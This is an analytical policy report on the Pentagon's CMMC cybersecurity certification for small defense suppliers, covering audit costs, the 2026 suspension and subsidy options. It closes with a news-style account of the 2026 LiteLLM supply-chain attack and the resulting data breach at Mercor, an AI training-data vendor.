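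| Annual revenue | First audit, as a share of one year's revenue | The same cost spread over three years | SBA's upper total, as a share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 3.4% | 1.1% a year | 19.8% |
| $10 million | 1.0% | 0.3% a year | 5.9% |
| $50 million | 0.2% | 0.07% a year | 1.2% |

For the smallest firm, with $3 million in revenue, the audit would cost 1.1 percent of revenue. That is almost a quarter of the roughly $141,000 the firm would spend on IT each year under the assumptions Gonzales and colleagues used.

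Total revenue also matters less than how much of it comes from defense. Suppose the shop earns a 10 percent profit on defense orders and cannot raise its prices. To earn back $102,000 in three years, it needs $340,000 a year in defense sales. If defense is a tenth of its business, or $300,000 a year, the audit costs more than the work earns, and it makes sense to stop taking defense orders. If defense is all of its business, the shop earns $900,000 over the three years and will probably pay. At SBA's upper figure, it would need almost $2 million a year in defense sales to break even. The suppliers most likely to leave are therefore those with plenty of commercial customers, presumably including some of the best.

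A shop that can raise its prices has less reason to leave defense work. Stacy Bostjanick of the Pentagon said in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) that contractors would pass the cost of certification on to the government and that program budgets would have to rise. Passing on the cost is easier for a prime with a cost-reimbursement contract than for a shop that sells brackets at a fixed price. CSIS adds that during the rulemaking the Pentagon declined to say that companies could recover the cost of repeat audits. A firm seeking its first defense order is worse off, because it must pay for the audit before it knows whether it will win any work.

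### Too few assessors

GAO reviewed the program in March 2026, four months before the suspension. It found that the Pentagon's plans covered six of seven elements of a complete strategy but only partly addressed the seventh, outside factors that could make the program fail. The most obvious of these factors was a shortage of assessors.

As of December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms. Another 14 had passed the government's assessment but lacked authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the assessment. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an audit.

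If about 80,000 contractors need a Level 2 certificate and renew it every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 audits a year. With one lead assessor per audit, each of the 290 lead assessors would have to lead 92 a year, or nearly two a week. If each audit took a lead assessor two weeks, a figure invented for illustration, the program would need about 1,100 lead assessors. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the officials who suspended the program also pointed to the workload, emphasizing that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually need assessment.

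The calculation overstates the problem for the first year, because the requirement would have arrived gradually with new contracts. More people would also have trained as assessors once the work was certain. Under the suspension, assessors with no audits to do will find other jobs, so a later restart may begin with fewer than 633.

Pentagon officials told GAO they had not assessed such risks because the risks were outside their control. They expected to manage them with waivers, which let a program office leave the CMMC requirement out of a contract. GAO replied that waivers would not produce more assessors and that too many waivers would defeat the purpose of the program. Pentagon policy also considered waivers inappropriate for work that only cleared contractors could do. An uncleared shop that supplied such a contractor would still have needed a certificate, even if no assessor was available.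 GAO recommended that the Pentagon document these risks and plan for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

Pentagon staff were not ready either. The program office wanted 70 percent of the relevant acquisition workforce, or about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the start. By September 2025, 267 had finished it. These staff decide what level a contract needs, and those who do not understand the difference between contract information and CUI may well ask for the stricter level to be safe.

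NIST, the federal standards agency, issued Revision 3 of its security requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses Revision 2. Officials at the accreditation and training bodies told GAO that they might need up to a year to update their courses and exams after the Pentagon switches to Revision 3.

### What stopped in July 2026 and what continued

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its under secretary for acquisition, announced the CMMC suspension on July 13. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) reports that the decision surprised many companies, although people had complained about the cost for years.

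According to Ramish and Prince, the two officials' memos required program managers to remove requirements for outside audits from open requests for bids as soon as practicable. Contracting officers had to remove them from existing contracts at the next option period or routine change. New contracts could require only a self-assessment, at Level 1 or Level 2, and program offices could no longer waive it during the review. On September 3, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, made the removal of audit requirements binding on contracting officers, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

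The suspension affected private auditors and also removed Level 3 requirements, under which the Pentagon's own assessors would have visited the companies with the most sensitive CUI.

The contract clause stayed in force, with all its security and reporting duties. Companies with CUI must also enter their self-assessment results in a Pentagon database, and the Pentagon treats a Level 2 self-assessment as lapsed if the company fails to affirm it each year. CMMC's 180-day limit on fixing gaps also remains. The Pentagon promised "select government-led assessments" too, which Ramish and Prince take to mean the kind its assessment center already carried out under older contract terms. These assessments are unlikely to reach many third-tier suppliers, because the Pentagon often does not know who they are.

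The memos did not explain how to change subcontracts. If the hinge maker's order requires the bracket shop to get an outside audit, the suspension does not cancel that term. A prime worried about its own liability can keep asking for audits, and a small supplier may have little choice but to agree.

### The case against mandatory audits

Davies's memo called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industrial base quickly and said the burden on small and nontraditional firms was often prohibitive. Duffey cited "paralyzing costs", and Kelly Loeffler, the head of the SBA, called CMMC an "untenable barrier". The break-even calculation supports these criticisms for one important group, firms that do defense work as a sideline. If the only shop that can machine a certain bracket stops taking defense orders, the program that needs the bracket may have to wait while another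 shop learns to make it, which is a loss to the military even if nobody steals anything.

The shortage of assessors strengthens their argument. Under Phase II, a shop with excellent security could have lost an order just because no assessor was available. Spending more on security would not have solved that problem.

Davies also objected in Harper (2026), *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, that an audit describes a company's security at one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, adding that the danger was growing because advanced AI lets attackers work at new speed and scale. Her other objection was that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack.

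The objection about timing is correct, but it applies equally to the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept. A self-assessment done every three years goes out of date as quickly as an audit done every three years, and a shop has less reason to be strict when it grades itself. The objection about production lines supports adding requirements more than it supports removing audits. A firm can lose its drawings while its machines run normally, as probably happened at some of the firms in the South Korean thefts.

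The Pentagon chief information officer's office acknowledged that government offices mark CUI inconsistently and that companies regard this as one of their main problems. A small supplier may therefore pay for Level 2 because someone marked an ordinary document as CUI, or because a prime contractor was unsure and asked for the higher level.

### The case for mandatory audits

Supporters of audits argue that self-reporting has failed. Katie Arrington, the Pentagon official who led the creation of CMMC, promoted outside assessment because companies' own assurances had not worked. CSIS cites a 2022 inspector general review in which all ten research contractors examined fell short of the federal standard. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) argues that the government needs confidence that contractors protect its data, and that self-assessment is not equivalent to an independent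 check.

They also argue that the complaints about cost are partly misdirected. CSIS observes that some critics confuse the price of an audit with the larger price of meeting the standard, and the suspension removes only the price of the audit. On the official figures, the bracket shop saves at most $102,000, and somewhat less in practice, because it still has to document and score its own security. If it lacks the required security measures, it still has to buy them. A firm that says the full $594,000 would put it out of business is therefore close to admitting that it has not put in place the security measures it agreed to when it signed the clause.

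Honest companies also lose when nobody checks the security scores that suppliers report. Suppose two shops bid for the bracket. One has spent $200,000 on security, and the other has spent nothing but reported the same score. The second can offer a lower price, and the hinge maker has no easy way to tell them apart. An audit would remove that advantage.

The False Claims Act may deter some false reports, although a lawsuit comes after the false report and often after the theft. Ramish and Prince think companies' risk under the act may have grown during the suspension, because companies must still affirm their compliance to stay eligible and no auditor will catch their mistakes first. They point to a recent series of settlements over companies' statements about their security.

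The Cyber AB told the task force that CMMC's market-based approach is the opposite of bureaucracy, but accepted that the program should cut duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. The Cyber AB's role depends on outside audits, so its defense of them deserves the same caution as a small contractor's claim that it cannot afford them. Surveys by companies that sell compliance services deserve caution too, because these companies profit when contractors feel unprepared and their customers are not a random sample of suppliers.

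### Evidence that suppliers left

There appears to be no published count of suppliers that stopped defense work because of CMMC. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the suspension followed government research whose forecasts suggested the rule would drive many businesses away. GAO likewise listed the departure of small firms as a risk but did not report that it had happened.

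The number of defense suppliers has fallen. Ramish and Prince write that the industrial base, and small firms' part in it, has shrunk significantly over the past 15 years. Most of that period was before the first CMMC contract terms, so other causes must explain much of the decline. Mandatory audits cannot have driven out many firms directly, because the general requirement never took effect. Some suppliers may have left because a prime or a program office asked for an audit ahead of schedule, or because they expected one. The Pentagon would have trouble counting them, because it can see which companies stop winning its own contracts but would not notice if a third-tier shop stopped bidding to supply brackets.

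The best recent evidence of what companies think is the response to the request for comments that the Pentagon issued with the suspension. The request's purpose, as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on small, medium and nontraditional companies. Harper reports that Davies told a cybersecurity conference in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that people rather than AI were reading them. Another 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said more than half of the respondents favored pausing the program and making some reforms.

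That is weaker support than it sounds, because someone who wants better CUI marking and someone who wants to abolish audits could both favor a pause with some reform. The respondents also chose to write in, and a request for ways to reduce burdens will attract people who feel burdened. But firms that had already left defense work had little reason to answer, so the responses could understate how many left.

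A later breakdown of responses makes the Pentagon's explanation look less complete. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes an October 26 investigation by Federal News Network, which obtained internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also cited the cost of outside audits. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, but its account fits the official estimates, in which the assessor's fee is less than a third of the cost of an audit and a small part of SBA's upper total. Most of these expenses remain during the suspension.

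### Evidence that certification prevents theft

The evidence that certification works is no better. In December 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon had no measures of whether CMMC was achieving results such as reduced risk to sensitive information. The Pentagon has since developed some, according to GAO's 2026 report. But it suspended the audits before they became a general requirement, and there appears to be no public comparison of thefts at certified and uncertified suppliers. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because firms that volunteer for an early audit probably had better security to begin with.

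Audits would probably help. An assessor who tested the Adelaide firm's network would almost certainly have found the default passwords and the shared administrator password, and the firm might have fixed them to pass. The measures that American agencies recommended after the Russian campaign against cleared contractors, such as a second login step and better logging, overlap heavily with the 110 requirements. But an audit covers only the systems within its scope, so it would probably miss an engineer's personal email account. A firm that passes can also leave a serious flaw unpatched months later.

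The more a theft costs, the less an audit has to reduce the risk to be worth its price. Spread over three years, the official cost estimate comes to $34,000 per small firm per year. To use invented percentages, if an audit lowered a firm's yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 5 percent, the program would spend about $680,000 for each theft it prevented. If the chance fell only to 9 percent, it would spend $3.4 million. Either amount could be worth spending to protect the design of a missile seeker but not the drawing of one bracket, which is a reason to audit some suppliers and not others.

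For only about $31 million in fees, the Pentagon could have assessors audit 1,000 randomly chosen suppliers that had graded themselves, then compare the results with the scores the firms had reported. This would show how far the Pentagon can trust the self-assessments it now relies on, though not how many thefts audits prevent.

### The options in October 2026

The reform task force first met on July 16 and had until about September 11, 60 days after the suspension, to review the program. CSIS expected it to publish a report at the end. Two days before the deadline, Davies said that her staff were still reading the responses and that the Pentagon had not decided how to prove that contractors were following federal policy.

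On October 27 Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' summary of that article lists clearer guidance for assessors, better CUI marking and better explanations of which systems a company must protect. Changes that would take longer include crediting companies for work done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to Revision 3. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form.

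The Pentagon had approved none of these options. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, and the suspension was still in force on November 10, when Phase II would have begun.

Better marking is the easiest of these steps to defend because it would spare firms without real CUI the cost of Level 2 and give the small number of assessors fewer companies to visit. Moving to Revision 3 would help small firms less. Ramish and Prince note that the standard has become more burdensome with its revisions, and a separate federal rule proposed in June 2026 would require Revision 3 anyway.

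The effect of restarting certification for fewer companies would depend on how the Pentagon chose them. If it audited only firms with large contracts, it would reach the primes and major subcontractors, which can best afford the cost, but miss small suppliers such as a shop that makes brackets. If it chose firms by the sensitivity of the data they hold, it would have to include some very small ones, which it would first need to identify. Subsidized or shared security could help those firms afford the cost.

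## Giving small suppliers protection they cannot buy

In 2020, Gonzales and colleagues proposed that the Pentagon give small defense firms free or discounted security tools and have specialists watch the firms' networks. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, the NSA and the Army now offer parts of this package, but published figures suggest that these services reach few small firms, and there appears to be no public evidence that they reduce theft. Another remedy is to keep sensitive files off small firms' networks, though this doesn't work for every job.

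### Free tools and shared monitoring

Under the RAND proposal, membership would be voluntary. The Pentagon would buy security tools in bulk and pass them on to member firms. In return, each firm would send data from its tools to a security operations center, a team of analysts who look for intruders and tell the firm how to respond. The data would include alerts, activity logs and records of network connections, but not the contents of files. Free software from the Pentagon would strip out CUI, company secrets, correspondence and employees' personal information before the data left the firm.

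At the bracket shop, the tools would apply new threat information automatically, and the center's analysts would decide which alerts mattered. Because the center would watch many small firms, it could also notice the same attacker at several of them and warn the rest. The shop's IT employee would still have to act on the advice, for example by disconnecting a server or resetting every password. Gonzales and colleagues expect that free tools should allow firms to hire more security staff. That seems optimistic for a $3 million shop that spends perhaps $8,000 a year on security.

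Bulk buying would also let the Pentagon vet the products. The study cites a finding that Chinese companies own nearly a third of the providers of virtual private networks, which employees use to connect securely from outside the office. A small firm is unlikely to check who owns its provider.

The proposal has two versions of the center. In Option A, the Pentagon runs it and connects it directly to the firms' networks, so its analysts can respond to an intrusion as it happens. In Option B, American security companies vetted by the Pentagon run several centers on US soil. These centers pass cleaned-up data to a Pentagon monitoring office that has no direct connection to the firms. Option B makes it less likely that a firm's secrets reach the government by mistake, but it may cost more because the Pentagon would pay for more centers.

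Gonzales and colleagues do not choose between the two options. Option B is probably better for small suppliers, since many contractors are reluctant to let officials see their networks. But each security company would be an obvious target for attackers, like any IT provider with access to many defense firms.

### Who would get which tools

The study sorts small firms by the value of their data. CUI is high-value if it gives a weapon a capability that no substitute can match. It is moderate-value if a substitute exists but costs more and performs somewhat worse. Firms without CUI would get no tools.

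| Protection | Moderate-value CUI | High-value CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Better firewall, intrusion detection, automatic patching, email screening and monitoring of each computer | Yes | Yes |
| Second login step | Simple and cheap | Cryptographic, and much harder to steal |
| Controls on data leaving the firm | Basic filters | Software that tags key files and blocks unauthorized copying or sending |

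The bracket drawing would probably count as moderate-value, because another shop could make a similar part. The plating firm's recipe might be high-value if nobody can match it, even though it comes from lower in the chain. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but an official who rated each of the Adelaide firm's files separately could easily have missed the value of the whole collection, which held partial information on several aircraft and ships. Gonzales and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm's own declaration may not be enough to tell high-value data from moderate-value data.

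Medium-sized firms would pay a larger share of the cost than small ones, and the largest primes would get few tools but could still receive warnings. A firm that earned only a fifth of its revenue from defense could put that work on a separate part of its network, and the Pentagon would protect only that part. The program would cover only US firms, so it would have excluded the firm in Adelaide. The study leaves open whether important foreign suppliers could join later.

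The study does not estimate the total cost, which depends mainly on how many firms qualify. If protection cost $30,000 per firm per year, a figure used here only for illustration, protecting 5,000 firms would cost $150 million a year. The Pentagon's forecast implies that roughly 87,000 small firms have controlled unclassified information (CUI), and protecting all of them would cost about $2.6 billion a year.

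### Firms' distrust of government monitoring

A company that lets the government monitor its network has to worry about how else officials might use the data. Gonzales and colleagues base their proposed legal protections on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from civil liability, antitrust claims and public-records requests when they share threat information. But the act also lets agencies use the information against some other crimes, including fraud, and to inform new security regulations, so a firm could help bring about rules that it cannot afford to follow.

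The study also proposes keeping the center separate from the FBI and the intelligence agencies, because a link to the FBI could expose employees to unrelated investigations and possibly violate their constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Outside auditors would check that the center kept each firm's data apart from its competitors'. At least 12 experts from outside the federal government would review the center's work every year. If a private company ran the center and broke the data rules, member firms could sue.

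Neither government agencies nor private parties could use the data in court. This is the hardest protection to accept. If the bracket shop had reported a second login step that it does not have, the center might see this, but the Justice Department could not use the evidence in a False Claims Act case. But without the ban, a firm that is honestly struggling to comply has good reason to stay out. A compromise would protect what firms share about intrusions but not false statements about their security. Either version would probably need a new law, since an agreement between the Pentagon and a supplier could not bind private plaintiffs.

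### Free services from the Pentagon and the NSA

The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) offers a review of a company's security, which the company can do alone or with the center's staff. DC3 describes a questionnaire of 299 questions in ten areas. According to a DC3 fact sheet, these areas correspond to the requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and the company then gets a report with suggested actions. At two minutes per question, the review would take about ten hours. This is a quick way for the bracket shop to find out what is wrong, but the list of repairs goes to the same IT employee.

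The center's free traffic monitoring, which covered only a little over 350 firewalls in 2026, is closer to the RAND proposal. Outside researchers also look for flaws in companies' internet-facing systems, and the center checks their findings before the companies make repairs. These researchers might well have found the unpatched helpdesk portal in Adelaide. A firm can use this service without joining the threat-sharing program. No published figures appear to show how many small firms use each service, what the services cost the government, or whether users suffer fewer thefts.

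SecurityWeek reported that more than 600 organizations had enrolled in the NSA's free services by the end of 2023, and the NSA gave a figure of more than 1,000 in 2024. These ranged from major service providers to small makers of critical components, but the NSA does not appear to have published a breakdown by size. The NSA says small businesses make up 70 percent of the supply chain. If the enrolled companies had the same mix, about 700 would be small, but small firms may be less likely to hear about the services or have time to set them up.

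An NSA official told MeriTalk that the industrial base has about 300,000 companies, which would mean that about one in 300 had enrolled. That share may understate the benefit, because one large service provider can pass protection on to many customers. The official also said the NSA had blocked 70 million malicious activities. That figure is hard to interpret because it may count attempted connections, in which case a single infected computer that tries to reach a blocked address once a minute would add more than 500,000 a year. The NSA does not appear to have published what the services cost or how many thefts they prevented.

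The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Strategy 2024* (2024) is meant to coordinate this work through fiscal year 2027. Its four goals are better coordination within government, stronger security at defense companies, continued production of critical goods during cyberattacks, and closer cooperation with industry. The strategy divides responsibility among five senior Pentagon offices, the NSA, the Cyber Crime Center, two other agencies, and the security chiefs and program managers of the military services, so a small supplier like the bracket shop would have trouble working out whom to call.

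None of the strategy's 12 objectives includes a target for how many firms to enroll or how much to reduce theft. Officials wrote that many of the efforts behind the strategy had already begun. One objective is to evaluate whether security rules and policies work, which would provide some of the missing evidence, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published such an evaluation.

### Shared workspaces

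A shared workspace goes further than monitoring. Employees do their defense work in a protected cloud system, and a specialist company maintains the servers. Gonzales and colleagues think this may be the most cost-effective form of their program. In their design, each firm has its own walled-off area. The firm's office computers work mainly as screens and keyboards and cannot store company files. The firm has to update only the unusual programs it uses.

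The Pentagon planned a small trial in 2024. David McKeown, then its deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, told Nextgov that up to 75 small businesses would test whether such a cloud could protect their data. He thought firms might eventually have to buy the service themselves, but that this would still be easier than securing their own networks. No enrollment figures, costs or results appear to be public.

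The Army's pilot, called NCODE, is larger. Gabe Camarillo, then the Army's undersecretary, announced it in October 2024. Breaking Defense's *Army to defend small businesses against hackers with NCODE secure cloud enclave* (2024) reports the Army's estimate that about half of the 12,000 small firms it worked with faced medium or high cyber risk. Army experts would run the workspace but keep it off the Army's own network, so firms could use their normal software without going through the slow approval process for programs on Pentagon computers. The U.S. Army's December 2024 request for information, *Next-generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE)* (2024), describes plans to include email, file storage, software development and digital engineering.

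The Army later moved the design from something like RAND's Option A toward Option B. The U.S. Army's *Next-Gen Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE) for Small Business* describes a marketplace where small firms deal directly with verified private providers. ExecutiveBiz's *Exostar Joins Army NCODE Initiative to Support DIB Cybersecurity* lists eight companies that can compete for the work. Only two of them, Exostar and ATX Defense, were active providers when Exostar published a guide for potential participants.

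That guide, Exostar's *A Standardized Pathway to Cybersecurity Compliance for the Defense Industrial Base*, explains that the Army identifies eligible firms, which a provider may then contact. Participation is voluntary and has no initial cost. The Army shares the funding with Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defense system. Each firm and its provider agree in writing on which security measures each is responsible for. The provider might update the servers, for example, while the firm decides which employees get accounts. A bracket shop could still have poor security in a well-protected workspace if it gave everyone access to every drawing.

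Sources disagree about the budget. Breaking Defense reported $26 million over two years. The U.S. Army's *Army announces effort to help small business meet cybersecurity requirements* reports that Camarillo was setting aside about $26 million "in both" fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which could mean $52 million in total. Summit 7, one of the eight providers, gives an initial budget of $49 million over five years.

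Summit 7 also told ExecutiveBiz that the pilot could support up to 1,000 organizations. At full capacity, $49 million spread evenly over five years would provide $9,800 per firm per year. That is far below the $66,000 to $103,000 that a firm with $10 million in revenue should spend on security each year under RAND's method. A shared system should be cheaper than separate ones, but the money may cover little more than getting started. The 1,000 firms would also be only about a sixth of those that the Army considered at medium or high risk. Summit 7 expected a wider launch within six months, with room for thousands of firms. There appears to be no public count of participants and no measured result.

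### Sending less data, or none to keep

A buyer can also reduce the risk by sending a supplier only the information it needs. The plating firm, for example, may need only a sketch of the surfaces to coat. This costs much less than protecting a whole network, but somebody has to prepare the reduced drawing and decide what is safe to leave out. If the buyer removes too much, the supplier may miss a design error or be unable to suggest a cheaper design.

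The Pentagon often decides too late which information needs protection. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) found that programs routinely pass important milestones before officials identify which information is sensitive. Guidance often arrives after companies have settled on a design and chosen their partners, when suppliers may already have the drawings. MITRE recommends that officials finish a basic protection plan before they approve a program's acquisition strategy or ask companies for bids.

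MITRE's evidence comes from 105 organizations, including 28 small businesses. Its headline total of 6,734 companies mostly counts firms that industry groups and security providers represented, so the total is weaker evidence about individual machine shops than it appears.

When a supplier needs to see a drawing but not keep it, the buyer can put the drawing in a protected workspace. The file stays on the server, and the supplier's computer shows an image of it. This would be especially useful during bidding, because a shop has to study the drawing to quote a price. If the shop loses the bid, the buyer can end its access instead of trusting it to delete a copy.

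An intruder on the shop's computer could still take screenshots or use the employee's login. But the intruder would have to open files one by one or defeat the workspace's download limits, and the provider might notice either. In Adelaide, by contrast, the intruder compressed a 30-gigabyte folder and copied it.

Removing copies can greatly reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier example of a prime and 20 suppliers with the same file, the yearly chance of at least one theft was 88 percent. Suppose that 15 of the suppliers can work without a copy, that viewing creates no other risk, and that the workspace has the same 2 percent chance of a break-in as the prime. The yearly chance of theft then falls to about 43 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the five suppliers that still need the file.

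The bracket shop is likely to be one of those five. Its cutting machine needs a program made from the drawing, not just a picture on a screen, and a thief who stole that program could reconstruct much of the part's shape. The measuring equipment needs the dimensions and tolerances too. Machines like these may also run old software that the shop cannot easily update. MITRE heard complaints that security rules for industrial equipment and older systems do not account for such limits. The NCODE pilot does not solve this problem yet. According to Exostar's guide, it offers only office tools such as email and documents at first, with manufacturing environments to come later.

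The shop could still keep fewer files on the factory network by storing old drawings in the workspace and bringing a file over only while the machines need it. If only ten of its 400 drawings were needed for current jobs, a thief on that network would find ten. The shop could also give the factory network no direct connection to the internet, although that separation can easily fail, as it did at the South Korean company that left a test link open.

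Sending a supplier less data does not protect secrets the supplier created. The hinge maker cannot withhold the plating firm's recipe, because the hinge maker never had it. The plating firm could put its own records in a shared workspace, but it may not want its most valuable knowledge on a system the government pays for. Some of that knowledge will also be in machine settings and employees' heads.

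### One shared system as a richer target

A system that holds many firms' files is more attractive to a spy than any one of those firms, but it can still reduce average losses. Suppose 1,000 firms keep files on their own networks and each has a 10 percent chance of losing them in a year. On average, 100 firms lose their files each year. Now suppose they all move to one workspace, where stolen passwords still expose 3 percent of the firms each year and there is a 1 percent yearly chance that an attacker takes everything. The average falls to about 40 firms a year, but in the worst case all 1,000 lose their files at once. With these invented figures, the workspace is better on average unless the yearly chance of that worst case is above about 7 percent.

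Losing the details of many weapons at once could be much worse than losing them gradually, so averages are not the only consideration. Giving each firm a separate area helps, as long as an attacker cannot get around the separation through the provider's administrator accounts. Dividing the firms among eight providers also limits the damage from one break-in, although it creates eight targets. The benefit would be smaller if several providers built on the same commercial cloud, since one flaw there could affect them all.

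### Paying for private companies' security

The case against subsidies is that a supplier profits from its contracts and should pay for its own security. Free help also does not reimburse competitors that have already paid for theirs. Gonzales and colleagues answer that defense firms face foreign governments with far greater resources, and that the government already protects companies from other criminals through the police. The comparison is limited, because the police do not pay for a company's own security equipment. It fits the monitoring center better than free computers and storage, which a firm would have to buy even if nobody were trying to steal from it. The study itself recommends looking for other ways to fund the cloud.

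Without a subsidy, the Pentagon may still end up paying for suppliers' security through higher prices. With a direct subsidy, the government can get bulk discounts, help new suppliers that have not yet won an order, and limit the help to firms whose data is worth protecting.

*Cybersecurity for Innovative Small and Medium Enterprises and Academia*, a 2022 report by Kramer, Teplinsky and Butler from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposes tax credits instead. Private experts would run security for small firms and universities that work on important new technologies. A young company with no profit owes little tax and could not use an ordinary credit, but these credits would be transferable, so the company could presumably sell them to someone who does owe tax and spend the proceeds on security. This would avoid a Pentagon-run monitoring center, but the focus on new technologies could exclude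 a shop that makes conventional brackets for a fighter jet.

When a temporary subsidy ends, a firm that has moved its email and drawings into an NCODE workspace may find it expensive to leave. If it cannot afford the full price, it will have to move the files back to its own network, where the Army thought they were at risk.

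## The 2026 breaches at vendors of AI developers

AI developers also give sensitive work to outside companies such as Mercor, a San Francisco startup that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to make training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In March 2026, criminals stole data from Mercor after a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. Two weeks after the attack on LiteLLM, a group of hobbyists gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. They reportedly used information from the Mercor theft to find it.

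### How the malicious code reached Mercor

LiteLLM gives programmers a single way to connect their software to more than 100 AI models. It is downloaded nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their own code. Hackers had altered Trivy, and LiteLLM's system ran the altered copy because the developers had not specified which version to use. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), every step of LiteLLM's release process shared one computing environment, which also held the passwords for publishing new versions. Trivy could therefore read the passwords, although it only needed to read the code.

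On March 24 the hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python libraries. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched each infected computer for passwords, cloud account keys and database logins, and sent what it found to the hackers. Security companies blame a group called TeamPCP, which specializes in hiding malicious code in software that programmers install.

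A rate of 95 million downloads a month averages out to about 88,000 every 40 minutes. Many of these would have been automated repeats or requests for an older version, so the number of companies that ran the malicious code was much smaller. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*).

Customers who had set their systems to install a specific older version of LiteLLM were safe. Those who asked for the newest version got the malicious code, as did some who had never chosen LiteLLM but installed another program that depended on it. Mercor does not appear to have said which of these happened in its case. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people whose data was stolen, describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy but not LiteLLM.

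The 40 minutes were long enough because the hackers wanted passwords, which keep working after the malicious software is gone. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, had watched TeamPCP test which stolen passwords and keys were still valid and start exploring victims' cloud accounts within a day. The thieves reportedly got into Mercor with a stolen login for the company's private network.

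Mercor said in its notice that the intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data, and that it had detected the activity quickly. Six days is quick compared with the four or five months in Adelaide, but it was enough time to steal data. By March 27 at the latest, LiteLLM was advising affected users to treat every password and key on their systems as stolen. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, announced on March 30 that it had Mercor's data. It is unclear from the published dates whether Mercor found the intruder before or after that announcement.

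Investors had valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, and its annualized revenue was about $500 million, so it was not a struggling small supplier. LiteLLM is closer to the small firms in the defense supply chain, at least in its security staffing. Its chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, wrote the public explanation themselves and ended it with a job advertisement for a security engineer.

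### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

Mercor confirmed on March 31 that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. According to Hartman, Mercor was the first organization to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Its investigation, with help from Google's Mandiant and other outside specialists, ended in June. This table separates the investigation's findings from the claims of Lapsus$ and of people suing Mercor.

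| Subject | Mercor's findings | Claims by Lapsus$ or in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | An intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gave no total | Up to 4 terabytes |
| Experts | A "very limited subset" of nearly 5 million had sensitive information affected | A 211-gigabyte user database, about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, and personal details of more than 40,000 people |
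| AI developers | "Very limited" impact on customer information | Internal messages and other company records that could include customers' projects |
| Mercor's own software | No finding published | 939 gigabytes of source code |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. The samples make it more likely that the gang had real data, but do not show how much. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims or immediately reply to The Record. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Mercor itself found that the breach had exposed about four terabytes. Neither of Mercor's June statements includes that figure, which appears to have come from the thieves.

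A gang selling data has reason to make the collection sound large, while a company trying to keep its customers has reason to make it sound small. Their accounts of the personal data may not conflict, though, since 40,000 people are only 0.8 percent of five million.

The disagreement about customers' information is harder to resolve. In its June findings, Mercor (2026) said the impact was limited because many of its customers run projects on their own platforms. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the remaining customers, and it may not cover conversations about projects in Mercor's own chat channels. Mercor said it had given each customer findings about that customer's data, so the developers probably know much more than the public does.

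The total size of the theft is a poor measure of what AI developers lost. According to the gang, nearly three-quarters of the data was interviews and identity documents, which are valuable to identity thieves but nearly useless for building a model. The instructions for a confidential training project, however, might take up less space than a minute of video.

### What a data vendor knows about training

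Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of general text, much of it from the web. They then pay for smaller, more expensive sets of examples in fields where the model is weak. Suppose a developer wants its model to review merger contracts. It might order 2,000 contracts with hidden problems, along with answers by experienced lawyers and a scoring guide. The guide could give five points for noticing that a contract has no limit on damages and deduct three for citing a clause that does not exist. During training, the model reviews each contract, software scores the review against the guide, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

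To fill this order, the vendor has to know what the developer wants the model to learn and what the developer counts as a good answer. The vendor may also see examples of the current model's mistakes, so that the lawyers can write problems the model gets wrong. The vendor's invoices show how much the developer is spending on law compared with medicine or finance. A competitor with these records could learn what the developer plans to improve next and train its own model on the same contracts and scoring guide.

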